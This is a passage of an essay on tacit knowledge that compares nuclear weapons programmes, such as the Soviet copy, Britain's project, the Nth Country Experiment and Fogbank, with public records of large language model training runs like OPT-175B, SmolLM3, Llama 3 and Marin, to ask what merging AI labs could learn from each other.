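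The Soviet Union tested its copy in 1949, four years later, which was slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent the original. Khariton wrote that his staff "had to do all the same calculations and experiments". When he asked for 70 people for the new design laboratory, officials questioned why he needed so many, but the laboratory eventually needed many times that number. The engineering caused more trouble than the nuclear physics. In 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer became Khariton's deputy, because the scientists were amateurs at production.

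Fuchs's description and an official American history published in 1945 saved the Soviet team from exploring as many alternatives as the Americans had, because the team could concentrate on an approach it knew would work. If two AI labs merged, they would probably get the same benefit first, since each could immediately cancel experiments that the other had already tried without success.

MacKenzie and Spinardi compared the Soviet programme with others. The intervals below follow from their dates.

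| Country | Programme began | First atomic test | Years to first test | Further years to first hydrogen bomb test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | 3 |

Every later programme took longer than the first to reach an atomic test. But each country also had to build an industry to produce nuclear material, and some had far less money or urgency than the wartime Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to infer from these times how long the learning itself took.

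The last column, however, shows that three of the four later programmes went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had. It helped that they knew a hydrogen bomb could be built, whereas doubts about early designs had delayed the Americans. MacKenzie and Spinardi also suggest that tacit knowledge matters more for a country's first weapon than for its later ones, and rival AI labs have already built the equivalent of a first weapon.

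Livermore's early history gives a better idea of how long design work alone takes, because the laboratory could use nuclear material that the United States already had. It opened in September 1952, and staff with the right clearance could read everything that Los Alamos had written down. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, failed, and the tower that had held the first bomb was still standing afterwards. A hydrogen bomb test in 1954 produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore's first success came in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

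Dennis takes Livermore's failures as a clear case of capable people failing for lack of tacit knowledge. But Livermore had deliberately tried new designs, and national programmes that began more cautiously seem to have succeeded at their first test. The failures are therefore better evidence that one team's files are of limited help to another team that tries something different. This limit would soon affect AI labs, because they seldom want to train last year's model again.

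Livermore and Los Alamos were also rivals and got on badly, even though they had the same owner. Los Alamos staff resented criticism from Edward Teller, Livermore's founder, and felt they had not received enough credit for the first hydrogen bomb explosion. Los Alamos managers treated Livermore correctly and gave it some technical help, but the tension made it harder for people to work together in person.

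### Britain: the returning staff and the later American designs

Over twenty members of Britain's wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, in many of its divisions. An American law ended the collaboration in 1946, and the British had to leave their written records behind. When Britain started its own bomb project in 1947, the former members of the mission wrote a "working manual" from memory, hoping to spare the new team from repeating most of the work done at Los Alamos. Fuchs, who the British did not yet know was a spy, remembered that work outstandingly well.

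The first British test came in October 1952, five years after the project began. The former Los Alamos people could list the bomb's components and explain its principle clearly, but none of them had worked on every part of the original project, and nobody had practical experience of some production jobs. Production workers had to practise techniques the team had only just invented. Scientists repeated experiments to recover numerical results they had left in America. In November 1944, planners had expected all of Britain's atomic energy research to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme employed over 5,000 non-industrial staff, more than 1,000 of them on weapons.

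Five years is too long an estimate for a merger. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and the country had fewer resources for making nuclear material. The British team also had only about twenty people, less than one per cent, from a laboratory whose technical staff had reached 3,000. In a merger, most of the staff would be available, at least at first. Managers might still find that only three people have ever done some essential job, so they would do well to identify those people before offering staff payments to leave.

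The British wanted an exact copy of the American bomb, for what they called "the safe feeling [of] making an object known to be successful". They had to give this up because their safety practices differed. The Americans had assembled their bomb on the ground, but the British thought it too dangerous for an aircraft to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight, which created a new risk. In September 1950 William Penney, who led the project, decided to change the central part of the design, and the team changed it again in 1951. Each change required new calculations and raised new doubts about whether the weapon would work.

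In 1958 a new agreement allowed the United States to give Britain weapon designs. Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb the year before, so this was closer to a merger between equals. The British still "anglicised" the American design, adapting it to the materials their suppliers could provide and to British factory methods and safety rules. The cooperation also needed help from American staff. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government documents, notes that a Livermore weapons designer led an office there that helped Britain develop warheads for its submarine missiles.

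The British changed the American design because it relied on working arrangements that Britain did not have. AI labs would run into similar differences. Suppose two labs merge. One lets nobody build on a new checkpoint until a safety team has spent four days examining it, but under the other's training recipe, the next stage starts the same evening. The merged lab must either change the recipe or drop the check. If it changes the recipe, it can no longer be sure of getting the original result.

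Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful programmes usually sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. They almost never recruited foreigners for important work. Five South African laboratory heads, for example, had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Governments with secret weapons programmes had other reasons to avoid foreigners, so this pattern doesn't show that a returning colleague teaches better than a hired expert. But a returning colleague does know which tools and skills the home team lacks. Merging AI labs could get this advantage by lending each other some engineers for a few months.

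### Three newcomers and a design on paper

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment, which seems to count against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. The lab asked young physicists with no background in weapons to design a nuclear weapon from public sources alone. The name referred to the unknown number of countries that might one day acquire the bomb. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, both recent PhDs, started the work. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression.

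Livermore had expected the experiment to take a year. It lasted until 1967, though the physicists put in only about three person-years of work. They then toured government agencies to describe their design, without knowing whether it was any good. A Livermore designer finally told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", according to the National Security Archive.

Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how, limited a new nuclear country. This may be right about the basic design, but the physicists it describes never had to build anything. They assumed that their imaginary country had laboratories, workshops and production plants, with staff who could use them. The Soviet and British programmes had most of their trouble with the work that this assumption left out.

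The three physicists also had more help than the phrase "public sources alone" suggests. According to Nautilus, when they wanted to run a test, they submitted a written description, and anonymous bomb designers calculated what the result would have been. Without meeting an expert, they got reliable results that a new programme could have obtained only with its own equipment and skilled experimenters. They were also in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates by ability. James Frank, who edited their report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. He thought stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that understanding was much harder to transfer.

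The physicists believed their own design was credible without a test, but did not see how an untested hydrogen bomb could be. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that simple, heavy weapons are "forgiving", and that designers need judgement most when they push a weapon close to its limits. For AI, this suggests that newcomers working from papers could match an older model much more easily than they could train a frontier model.

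### Knowledge that lies between specialties

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, criticised the idea of uninvention in 2007. He argued that knowledge of nuclear weapons is spread over many specialties, so what happens to it does not depend only on a small group of designers. He also thought that this knowledge changes when the work changes, rather than simply vanishing.

The training of designers did change in this way. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the weapons laboratories, argues that training became longer and more formal as the laboratories matured and testing ended, and that staff codified their knowledge more carefully. The effort continues, and Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) published a magazine issue about capturing, preserving and sharing information. A designer who learns from records and simulations knows different things from one who watched dozens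 of explosions, but without a nuclear test it is hard to establish whether she knows less.

MacKenzie and Spinardi did discuss machinists and production workers, so Sims's first objection is partly one of emphasis. His larger contribution is the idea of *transactional knowledge*, the know-how that lets groups with different expertise work together. With the scratched parts, a factory inspector had to know which scratches were worth reporting, and a designer had to know what the inspector meant by "slight". Neither had to know how to do the other's job. People gain this knowledge by working on shared projects, and they can lose it while remaining excellent at their own work. In Sims's account, designers and engineers who returned to joint projects after a long gap had to relearn how to work together.

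A merger of two AI labs could destroy transactional knowledge on its first day, even if nobody resigned. Suppose the new management combines one lab's pretraining team with the other's post-training team because each is the better of the two. The post-training engineers complain that the new model is "brittle". Their old colleagues would have known that this usually meant too little computer code in the training text, but their new colleagues spend two weeks looking for a fault in the optimiser. Management could avoid some of this by keeping together teams that already work well with each other, even if one is slightly weaker than its counterpart in the other lab.

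*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) also takes a broad view of how a country might give up its weapons for good. It treats the weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, and the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one of several changes that permanent disarmament would require. A country that kept the rest of the network would find it easier to train new people.

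### Fogbank

The United States made a secret material called Fogbank in the 1980s and later needed more of it to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. After this gap in production, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible, no longer knew how to make it. Government auditors found that the agency "had kept few records of the process" and that nearly all the experienced staff had retired or left, according to a passage quoted in Ink 19's *Doh! We forgot how to make the bomb!* (2009).

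NNSA had anticipated problems with producing Fogbank. According to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), it planned to build a new production facility early, practise in an existing pilot plant during construction, and consider a substitute material. But the new facility started about a year late, NNSA did not use the pilot plant as planned, and it developed a substitute only at a late stage. The first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008, and NNSA spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems. The Navy had meant to start replacing its old warheads in April 2008, but had to wait another year and replace ageing parts in the meantime, according to a GAO passage quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear-Warhead Upgrade Delayed; Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*.

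Lost knowledge was only part of the problem. GAO thought that NNSA might have avoided the delay and extra cost if it had followed its own plan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, read the report as blaming bad management at least as much as the lack of trained staff. Supporters and critics of new warheads both had a political interest in how the problem was explained. According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters had cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason the country could not keep refurbishing old warheads. Critics could point out that NNSA did learn to make Fogbank again, with the agency reporting successful production from the spring of 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

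In 2009 Los Alamos published its own explanation, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which traced the difficulty to an impurity that the material made in the 1980s had depended on. The original workers had not recognised the impurity's importance, and the new process did not reproduce it. This was unrecognised knowledge in Collins's sense, so fuller records or interviews with retired staff might not have helped.

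An AI lab could make the same mistake by tidying up its training code and data before handing them over. But unlike the makers of Fogbank, merged labs would still have the old system running. They could leave it untouched until the new version matched its results, and compare the two whenever something went wrong.

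## Replicating GPT-3: Meta's OPT-175B and its logbook

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. The paper described the model's design and many of its settings, but OpenAI kept the weights and training software private and let outsiders use the model only through an online service. Anyone who wanted to replicate the model had to start from the paper, much as physicists had tried to build the TEA laser from articles. In May 2022, 23 months later, Meta released OPT-175B, the first model from a team that had openly set out to replicate GPT-3 and could claim to have succeeded.

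Meta also released the 114-page logbook that its engineers kept during training. The engineers wrote down problems before they knew how they would turn out, whereas Collins and the historians of nuclear weapons depended largely on what people told them afterwards.

### Who tried to copy GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, Ben Cottier reported knowing of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3, one by Meta and one by EleutherAI, an independent group of researchers. EleutherAI's project, GPT-NeoX, began with free access to chips through a Google programme, but these were not enough for a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave, a cloud company, then let the group use its chips for free. The group trained a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. It never completed a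 full-sized run, so we can't tell from this project whether it had the skill to do so.

Other companies built comparable models without trying to copy GPT-3 exactly. DeepMind had trained Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, by December 2020, but Cottier estimates that it held back the paper for nine months. He was 85 per cent confident that every publicly known model of this kind had come from a machine-learning company with more than $10 million, working either alone or with a university or state body.

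The 23 months between the GPT-3 and OPT-175B papers are a poor estimate of how long the method takes to learn. Meta's project began nearly seventeen months after OpenAI's publication, lasted 78 days, and ended in early January 2022, four months before its paper appeared. Some of its members were learning relevant things during those seventeen months. Mikel Artetxe, for example, was first author on a 2021 Meta paper about a conventional model with 13 billion weights and a "sparse" one with 1.1 trillion, which used only some of its weights for each piece of text.

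### How far money can replace experience

The cost estimates Cottier made for Rethink Priorities come with 90 per cent intervals, ranges that he thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the true cost.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments and failed attempts | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
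| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Both teams spent more on trial and error than on the final run. A team that already knows which settings work could skip much of that trial and error. For OPT-175B, the first two rows differ by about $4 million, which is roughly the most such knowledge could have saved Meta in computing before the final run.

OPT-175B was cheaper partly because Meta had newer chips, which could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier also thought the job had become technically easier because companies had published methods and software since 2020. One important program was Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which splits a large model over many chips. A Brown University student who had replicated GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, said that with Megatron and enough money a high-school student could do it. Sid Black, one of the main developers of GPT-NeoX, told Cottier that Megatron-LM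 was really fast but frustrating and time-consuming to use and extend. Both may be right, since running a program like this takes less skill than changing it.

According to Cottier, a team's core members needed at least two years of combined experience training models with a billion weights or more. That is very little for a whole team, since four people with six months each would have it.

He also considered how a larger computing budget could make up for less experience. He thought only the top three to seven labs had the people and hardware to replicate GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million ($0.5–5 million), because almost everything had to work the first time. With about $10 million ($3–30 million), a team could fail more often and use its chips less efficiently, so it would need only about four people with two years of full-time experience between them.

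On these figures, about $8 million of computing makes up for the difference between a top lab and four people with modest experience. This estimate is very uncertain, because the two ranges overlap and part of the top labs' advantage was cheaper access to chips. Still, it suggests that two merged labs could make up for some missing know-how by paying for extra attempts. This works badly for their largest run, which they can seldom afford to attempt twice.

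### The runs that Meta threw away

Meta's team had 1,024 chips for three months. The engineers wrote in the logbook that leaving the chips idle cost $2,500 an hour, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of course notes that quotes from it. The team was therefore under constant pressure to keep something running.

Meta's team started with what it called "kitchen-sink" runs to test its software, design choices and data on a smaller model. These runs exposed serious problems with the data. According to *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022), parts of the Pile, a public text collection, seemed to make training less stable in models with 1.3 billion weights. The team saw a sudden jump in the gradients, the values that determine which way the optimiser moves each weight, and left those parts out. It also found that the Pile was full of duplicate documents and warned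 later users to remove them.

Some of the early tuning was wasted because the engineers could not trust the results. Their software had a bug in its tensor parallelism, the code that splits a single layer across several chips. More experienced engineers might have suspected the code sooner, but a routine test, such as checking that a split layer gives the same output as an unsplit one, could also have caught the bug, so it is weak evidence that the team lacked tacit knowledge.

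Run 11 was an early attempt at full scale. The engineers watched its loss and other measurements live, saw major problems, and stopped it. They had tested some settings themselves, but they could not test many at this size, and settings that had worked on small models did not always suit the large one. For the next attempt, run 12, they followed other teams' published settings as closely as they could. Most came from the GPT-3 paper, and the method for choosing the initial random weights came from the Megatron-LM code.

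The team probably didn't know in any detail why the new settings worked better, because a published recipe changes many things together. Susan Zhang, one of the project's leaders, wrote in the abstract for a later talk that the experimentation would look "rather haphazard" because the team had too little computing time to test every choice (circulated by Fu, 2023, in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). A talk on OPT-175B at @Scale, a series of engineering conferences, also covered the limits of carrying over results from small experiments.

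Run 11 is some evidence against the view that this skill is mostly unwritten. The engineers had run into trouble by relying on their own judgement, and published settings helped them recover. But they did need judgement to stop an expensive run before it used up their three months.

### When the loss diverged

Run 12 had problems too. The loss diverged several times, meaning it climbed and did not come back down. To find a good place to restart, the engineers used a number their software already kept for another purpose.

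Meta stored the weights as 16-bit numbers, which cannot hold very small values, and gradients are often very small. The software therefore multiplies the loss by a factor s before it computes the gradients, then divides the gradients by s. If a gradient is too large for 16 bits, the software skips that step and lowers s. If s keeps falling towards zero, that is a sign that the gradients are growing out of control.

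The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, the loss scale s tended to crash to zero and the outputs of the model's last layer to shoot up. They treated both as signs of the model's health, and restarted from a checkpoint where s was still at least 1 and after which the last layer's outputs would shrink instead of growing without limit. They then lowered the learning rate, and the run recovered.

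Zhang and colleagues only partly understood why lowering the learning rate worked. A lower rate moves the weights less at each step, so it is not surprising that it stabilized training. But they described the link between the warning signs and the divergences only as a correlation, and they did not explain what caused the divergences. They published the rule they had found, so an engineer elsewhere can now apply it without having sat through the run.

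The learning rate may have been too high from the start. In Meta's models, the peak rate generally falls as the models grow, from 0.0006 for the smallest to 0.00008 for the one with 66 billion weights. It rises again to 0.00012 for the 175-billion model, although that model and the 66-billion one processed the same amount of text at each step. If the higher rate caused some of the divergences, the team could have avoided them by setting a lower one. But training would have been slower, and nobody could have known beforehand that a lower rate was necessary.

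Early in the training the engineers also tightened gradient clipping, which limits how far one unusual batch of text can push the model. If a gradient g is longer than a limit c, the software shrinks it:

g → g × c/|g|

Meta's team lowered the gradient clipping limit, c, from 1.0 to 0.3, so a gradient of length 3 shrank to 0.3 instead of 1. This helped with stability, probably by bringing the unusually large gradients closer in size to the rest. Shrinking all the gradients equally would have changed almost nothing, because the team's optimiser, AdamW, already divides each gradient by the typical size of recent ones.

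Other guesses turned out worse. The engineers switched to a simpler optimiser mid-run, but progress soon stalled and they went back to AdamW. Resetting the loss scale s by hand rescued the run after some divergences but not others. A newer version of Megatron made the run faster and also slowed the growth in the model's internal outputs, which Zhang and colleagues reported but did not explain. Someone who had trained GPT-3 might have told the engineers in a single e-mail which of these ideas to skip.

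### The machines that broke

Many entries in the logbook are about hardware, such as "We need to swap out 68" and "Node down - requeue for 12.52a". A node is one machine with several chips. When one failed, the run stopped. The engineers ran diagnostic tests to find the faulty machine, removed any that failed the tests, and restarted from the last checkpoint. Here they generally knew why the fix worked, since they had taken out the broken part. This routine is easy to write down, and later teams automated most of it.

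Hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts in two months, and the engineers replaced more than 100 machines. Because the number of machines replaced was much higher than the number of manual restarts, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the software had also restarted the run automatically more than 70 times. Together, the manual and automatic restarts average about one every 14 hours. The run used 992 chips at a time. If each machine held eight, as was usual, the run used 124 machines at once, and the engineers replaced nearly that many.

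All these interruptions used up a large part of the schedule. The team's best speed was 147 trillion operations per second on each chip, and it put the whole training at about 4.3 × 10²³ operations. On all 1,024 chips this would take

4.3 × 10²³ / (1,024 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds

or about 33 days. The run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 days, so it was productive for about 52 per cent of the time. Zhang has given its length as 56 days, and that raises the share to 59 per cent. With 992 chips instead of 1,024, both shares go up by about two points.

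The run was probably working for somewhat longer than this, because the calculation uses the team's best speed and so counts slower running as partly lost time. In a talk on errors in model training, Bauer, Bode and colleagues said the run lasted 54 days, 18 of which were lost to errors. That leaves 36 useful days, close to the calculated 33, so the two estimates differ mainly in how long the run lasted.

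At $2,500 an hour, thirty lost days cost $1.8 million, about what Cottier thought the final run had cost. A more experienced team would have saved only part of that, because chips fail however experienced the team is. Neither estimate separates the time lost to broken machines from the time the engineers spent deciding what to do.

### How OPT-175B compared with GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B on 16 standard language tasks and compared it mainly with OpenAI's published scores. Without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on a few. On three others, the results of both model families varied erratically, probably because the tests were small (one had only 56 questions). With worked examples, OPT-175B's average score was lower than GPT-3's.

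Part of this gap may come from the testing. On one reading test, Zhang and colleagues ran OpenAI's own model through its online service and still could not reproduce OpenAI's published score. The two teams must have asked the questions or marked the answers differently. The missing detail was probably ordinary information that nobody had thought to publish, and merged labs could resolve such a difference by sharing their test scripts.

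The models also differed because they were trained on different text. OPT-175B was better at recognising hate speech than the version of GPT-3 available through OpenAI's service, but scored slightly worse on a test for stereotypes. Meta's researchers suspected that the unmoderated Reddit discussions in OPT-175B's training data had contributed to both results.

People who used both models often complained that OPT-175B was much worse than the tests suggested. The comparison was not quite fair, because OpenAI had changed its service since 2020, so they were partly comparing OPT-175B with a newer GPT-3. Cottier had counted OPT-175B as a successful replication in the Rethink Priorities study, which required a model to have the same design as the original and score within 2 per cent of it. Influenced by the complaints, he later said that he probably would not count it if he were starting the study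 again.

Jingfeng Yang, a scientist at Amazon, was harsher. The blog post *Why did all of the public reproduction of GPT-3 fail?* (2023) takes the failure for granted, and Yang's slides, *GPT-3/ChatGPT*, list possible causes. OpenAI had filtered its training data with a classifier, a small model that sorts good text from bad, but Meta and the makers of BLOOM, another public model of about the same size, had not. Yang also suspected duplicate text, a lack of variety in the data and the changes made in the middle of the run. These are educated guesses, because Yang compared finished models that differed in many ways, and such a comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

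Meta's team kept a huge run going for two months and finished it, so it could evidently operate the machines. If OPT-175B really was worse than GPT-3, Yang first suspects that the team chose its training text less well. A team can easily miss this problem during a run, because the loss also falls smoothly on mediocre text. The problem need not have come from a lack of tacit knowledge, since OpenAI had described its filter in the GPT-3 paper and Meta could have built something similar. But the paper did not supply the filtered text, and a reader could hardly tell how much filtering mattered compared with all the other steps. In a merger, the receiving team would get the text on the first day and could ask the people who had filtered it which steps had made a difference.

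### What DeepMind and Google were missing

Rethink Priorities ranked access to computing power as the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3 for the field as a whole, with expertise second. Cottier thought neither was the bottleneck at DeepMind and Google. Both already had the engineers, data and chips, but had not realised how useful such models would be or how predictably they would improve with size. His best guess was that learning of GPT-3's existence sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months.

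The knowledge that an approach works is explicit knowledge of the simplest kind, because a competitor can get it from a sentence and a convincing graph. Soviet bomb designers had a similar advantage once they knew that an atomic bomb worked. OpenAI's strongest rivals already had most of its unwritten skills, so they did not spend the two years before OPT-175B struggling to acquire them.

Gopher's seven months don't reliably show how long it takes to learn from a paper either. Geoffrey Irving, who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, told Cottier that colleagues at DeepMind had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived, before the GPT-3 paper came out. He thought GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Meta's Susan Zhang had also worked at OpenAI, but on scaling up reinforcement learning systems. That is a different kind of training, so she is more likely to have brought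 general habits than the recipe for GPT-3.

Meta's 78 days are the more useful figure for a merger. In that time a team with relevant experience, working from papers and public code, produced a model that came close to GPT-3 on many tests, though perhaps not in everyday use. A team with the original code and data and a few of the original engineers should need less time for the same job. But Meta was copying a model that had been public for well over a year, and it could check its results against published scores. Two labs combining their methods for a new and larger model would have no such scores, and some of their problems would be new to both.

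## Later public training records: from BLOOM to SmolLM3 and Marin

Like Meta with its OPT-175B logbook, BigScience kept a public record of a large training run in 2022. BigScience was a collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started to build an open version of GPT-3, and its "chronicles" cover its work on a model called BLOOM. Its engineers stored numbers in a 16-bit format with a much wider range than Meta's, so they had no loss scale to watch or reset. At Tsinghua University in Beijing, the team training GLM-130B noticed that gradients in the layer that turns tokens into numbers jumped a few steps before the loss did. The team shrank those gradients to a tenth of their size, and training became much more stable. Other teams could copy either of these settings instead of learning to spot the trouble.

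Records from 2025 and 2026 cover whole training runs, including the mistakes. They give a better idea of how much of this craft teams have now written down or built into software, and how much two merging labs would still have to learn from each other's staff.

### The SmolLM3 restart

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, on 11 trillion tokens. The run used 384 chips for nearly a month. The engineers had first tested their design in runs of 100 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the full length, and the results looked promising, but the full run went wrong within hours.

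The run's speed kept collapsing. The shared storage could not hold all 24 terabytes of training text and kept moving parts of it elsewhere, so the engineers copied the text onto every machine, but the speed still dropped. They then reproduced the drops on any single machine they chose, which ruled out broken hardware. The remaining difference between the run and the earlier tests was the planned number of steps. The program that fed text to the model was building an index that grew with the length of the run, so a short test was very unlikely to expose the problem.

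The engineers replaced that program with the one they had used for SmolLM2, their previous model. The loss then looked noisier, which reminded them of a shuffling fault they had tracked down years before. The replacement read each document in order, so one long, low-quality code file could fill a whole batch. They shuffled the text in advance, which took about an hour, and started again.

For two days everything looked normal. At about a trillion tokens, the engineers compared SmolLM3's test scores with those of SmolLM2's saved checkpoints at the same stage. SmolLM2 had been doing better, even though it had only 1.7 billion weights and a worse mixture of text. SmolLM3's loss was still falling and its scores were still rising, so without the older checkpoints the team might not have noticed the problem.

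The engineers had already tested every change to the model's design and data, so they suspected the training software. The most obvious difference from SmolLM2's training was tensor parallelism, because SmolLM2 fitted on one chip but the team had to split SmolLM3's layers across two. They trained a 1.7-billion-weight model with SmolLM3's design, data and settings, once with the splitting and once without. The split version had a consistently higher loss. They compared the weights of the two versions and traced the problem to the random seeds.

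A model's weights start as random numbers, which a computer generates from a value called a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. Hugging Face's software gave both chips the same seed, so both halves of a split layer started with the same weights. A simplified layer shows why this matters. Suppose one chip holds the weights A and C and the other holds B and D. For an input x, they jointly compute

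y = f(xA)C + f(xB)D

where f is a fixed function. With matching seeds, B = A and D = C, so y = 2f(xA)C, and the second chip contributes nothing new. Training will not necessarily repair this. The correction to each half depends on the input, the error in y and the weights in that half, which are all the same on both chips. The halves would then stay identical, and the layer would work as if it were half as wide.

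In a real model, small differences between the chips might make the halves diverge. Hugging Face reports only that the starting weights were correlated and that this made training less efficient. But the simplified case may help explain why a model with 3 billion weights was doing no better than one with 1.7 billion.

The engineers fixed the bug by adding each chip's number to the seed. When they repeated the comparison, the split and unsplit versions matched. They also trained 3-billion-weight models with both the old and the new design to check that nothing else was wrong. Then they restarted SmolLM3 from the beginning, because the faulty run would probably have produced a model about as good as SmolLM2 at almost twice the cost. They had lost a little over two days on 384 chips, or about 20,000 chip-hours.

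Hugging Face found and fixed the fault within a day of noticing the gap. The search was short mostly because the engineers had files to work from, including the old checkpoints, a data program known to work, and a record of which components they had tested. Only knowledge of the shuffling fault seems to have depended on somebody's memory. Two merged labs could pool their checkpoints in the same way if they had kept them and agreed on how to test them.

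The engineers' own judgement was less reliable. They had used the faulty splitting code in their short tests and had not suspected it because "their results made sense". The routine check that might have caught the OPT-175B team's tensor parallelism bug could easily have missed this one, because it affected only the starting weights and not the arithmetic.

### Recovering from broken machines

Software now does much more of the work of keeping a run going. OPT-175B's engineers restarted their run by hand at least 35 times in two months, on about 1,000 chips. Meta later trained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 16,000 chips. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that run stopped 466 times in one 54-day period, 419 of them unexpectedly. Staff had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the rest. The run did useful work more than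 90 per cent of the time, compared with between about half and two-thirds of the time for OPT-175B.

Better machines explain part of the improvement. Counting the automatic restarts that Meta estimated for OPT-175B, its run stopped about 105 times. Dividing by chips and days gives

OPT-175B: 105 / (992 × 63) ≈ 1.7 stops per 1,000 chip-days

Llama 3: 419 / (16,384 × 54) ≈ 0.5 stops per 1,000 chip-days

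Problems per chip were therefore less than a third as frequent. But Llama 3 used over sixteen times as many chips, so something still broke every three hours, too often for any team to have comfortably managed by hand for two months.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, a newer system that kept a three-month job on 9,600 chips productive for up to 97 per cent of the time. When a job hangs for no clear reason, ByteRobust compares what the program was doing on each machine and identifies the group that stands out. It then replaces the whole group with spares that have already passed their checks, even though most of the machines it removes may be healthy. ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint at every step while slowing training by less than 1 per cent, so nobody has to work out how often to save.

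ByteRobust can usually do without an expert's skill at finding the one bad machine, so nobody had to write that skill down. The exceptions are hard, and ByteDance's engineers once needed more than eight hours of testing to find some chips that were returning wrong numbers without reporting an error.

Staff also stop runs on purpose to change code or data. They did so 9,582 times in three months across all of ByteDance's training jobs, about 17 per cent of all incidents. New code brings new faults. In one month, Wan and colleagues looked at 62 cases in which a large job had tried to use memory it should not have, and traced 41 to the users' code. Two merged labs would be changing their code more than usual while they combined their systems. ByteRobust can return to the previous version when a change fails, but someone still has to find out what was wrong with the new one.

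Smaller teams can get some of this reliability from a supplier. Marin, an open research project led from Stanford University, trained its 32-billion-parameter model partly on chips that Google could take back at any time. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) describes recovery from these interruptions as "nearly automatic". Google has an interest in praising its chips, but Marin's staff did complete the run while working mostly on other things.

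Reinforcement learning is harder to protect from failures than pretraining because some chips generate answers while others update the model, and each role needs a different kind of recovery. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) presents RobustRL, reportedly the first system to handle failures in every role. In a test on mathematics, it kept the training of an 8-billion-weight model productive for 80 per cent of the time. Recovery is probably less automated in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, though the test conditions differ too much to compare this figure directly with ByteRobust's 97 per cent.

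### Preventing loss spikes

Marin's 32-billion-weight model had many more loss spikes than the project's earlier 8-billion-weight model. Marin publishes its work as it goes, so outsiders could look at the loss curve and give advice. According to Marin's retrospective, some said the run was doomed, some hedged, and others thought the spikes looked acceptable. The ability to read a loss curve is supposed to come with experience, so this disagreement is a reason to be careful about one expert's confident opinion.

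The engineers first tried to reduce the spikes. They lowered the limit on gradients from 1.0 to 0.2, and later limited any update that was much larger than recent ones. Luca Soldaini, who works on the open OLMo models at the Allen Institute for AI, suggested skipping suspicious steps altogether, and they modelled their version on OLMo's public code. None of these measures made much difference, and one of them was off by mistake for several thousand steps.

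After 80,000 steps and about 2.7 trillion tokens, the spikes became unavoidable. The engineers rebuilt the optimiser's records and then tried a different optimiser, called Muon, but the run soon became unstable again. Finally they changed the part of the model called attention, where it decides how much each token should draw on the others. The model gives each token a list of numbers called a query, q, and another called a key, k, and scores a pair of tokens by

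s = q·k / √d

where d is the length of the lists. If the scores become very large, one token gets nearly all the attention, and a small change in the weights can alter the result abruptly. QK-Norm, the method that Marin adopted, rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before comparing them. The engineers kept the existing weights, and the model regained the lost ground within about 10 billion tokens. The spikes disappeared entirely.

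The OLMo team, Google DeepMind and others had already reported that QK-Norm helps to prevent spikes. Marin's engineers had this explicit knowledge but misjudged whether they needed QK-Norm. They admit to "some hubris" because their 8-billion-weight model and a trial with 70 billion weights had both been stable without it. A colleague who had seen a similar run fail might have persuaded them sooner.

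Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used another method for Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion weights that uses 32 billion of them for each token. In a smaller test with Muon, its engineers had seen attention scores pass 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability. K2's type of attention did not allow QK-Norm. *Kimi K2* (2025) explains their alternative, QK-Clip, which acts after each training step. If the largest score in one part of the attention, S, exceeds a limit τ, the software multiplies the weights that produce the queries and those that produce the keys by

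√(τ/S)

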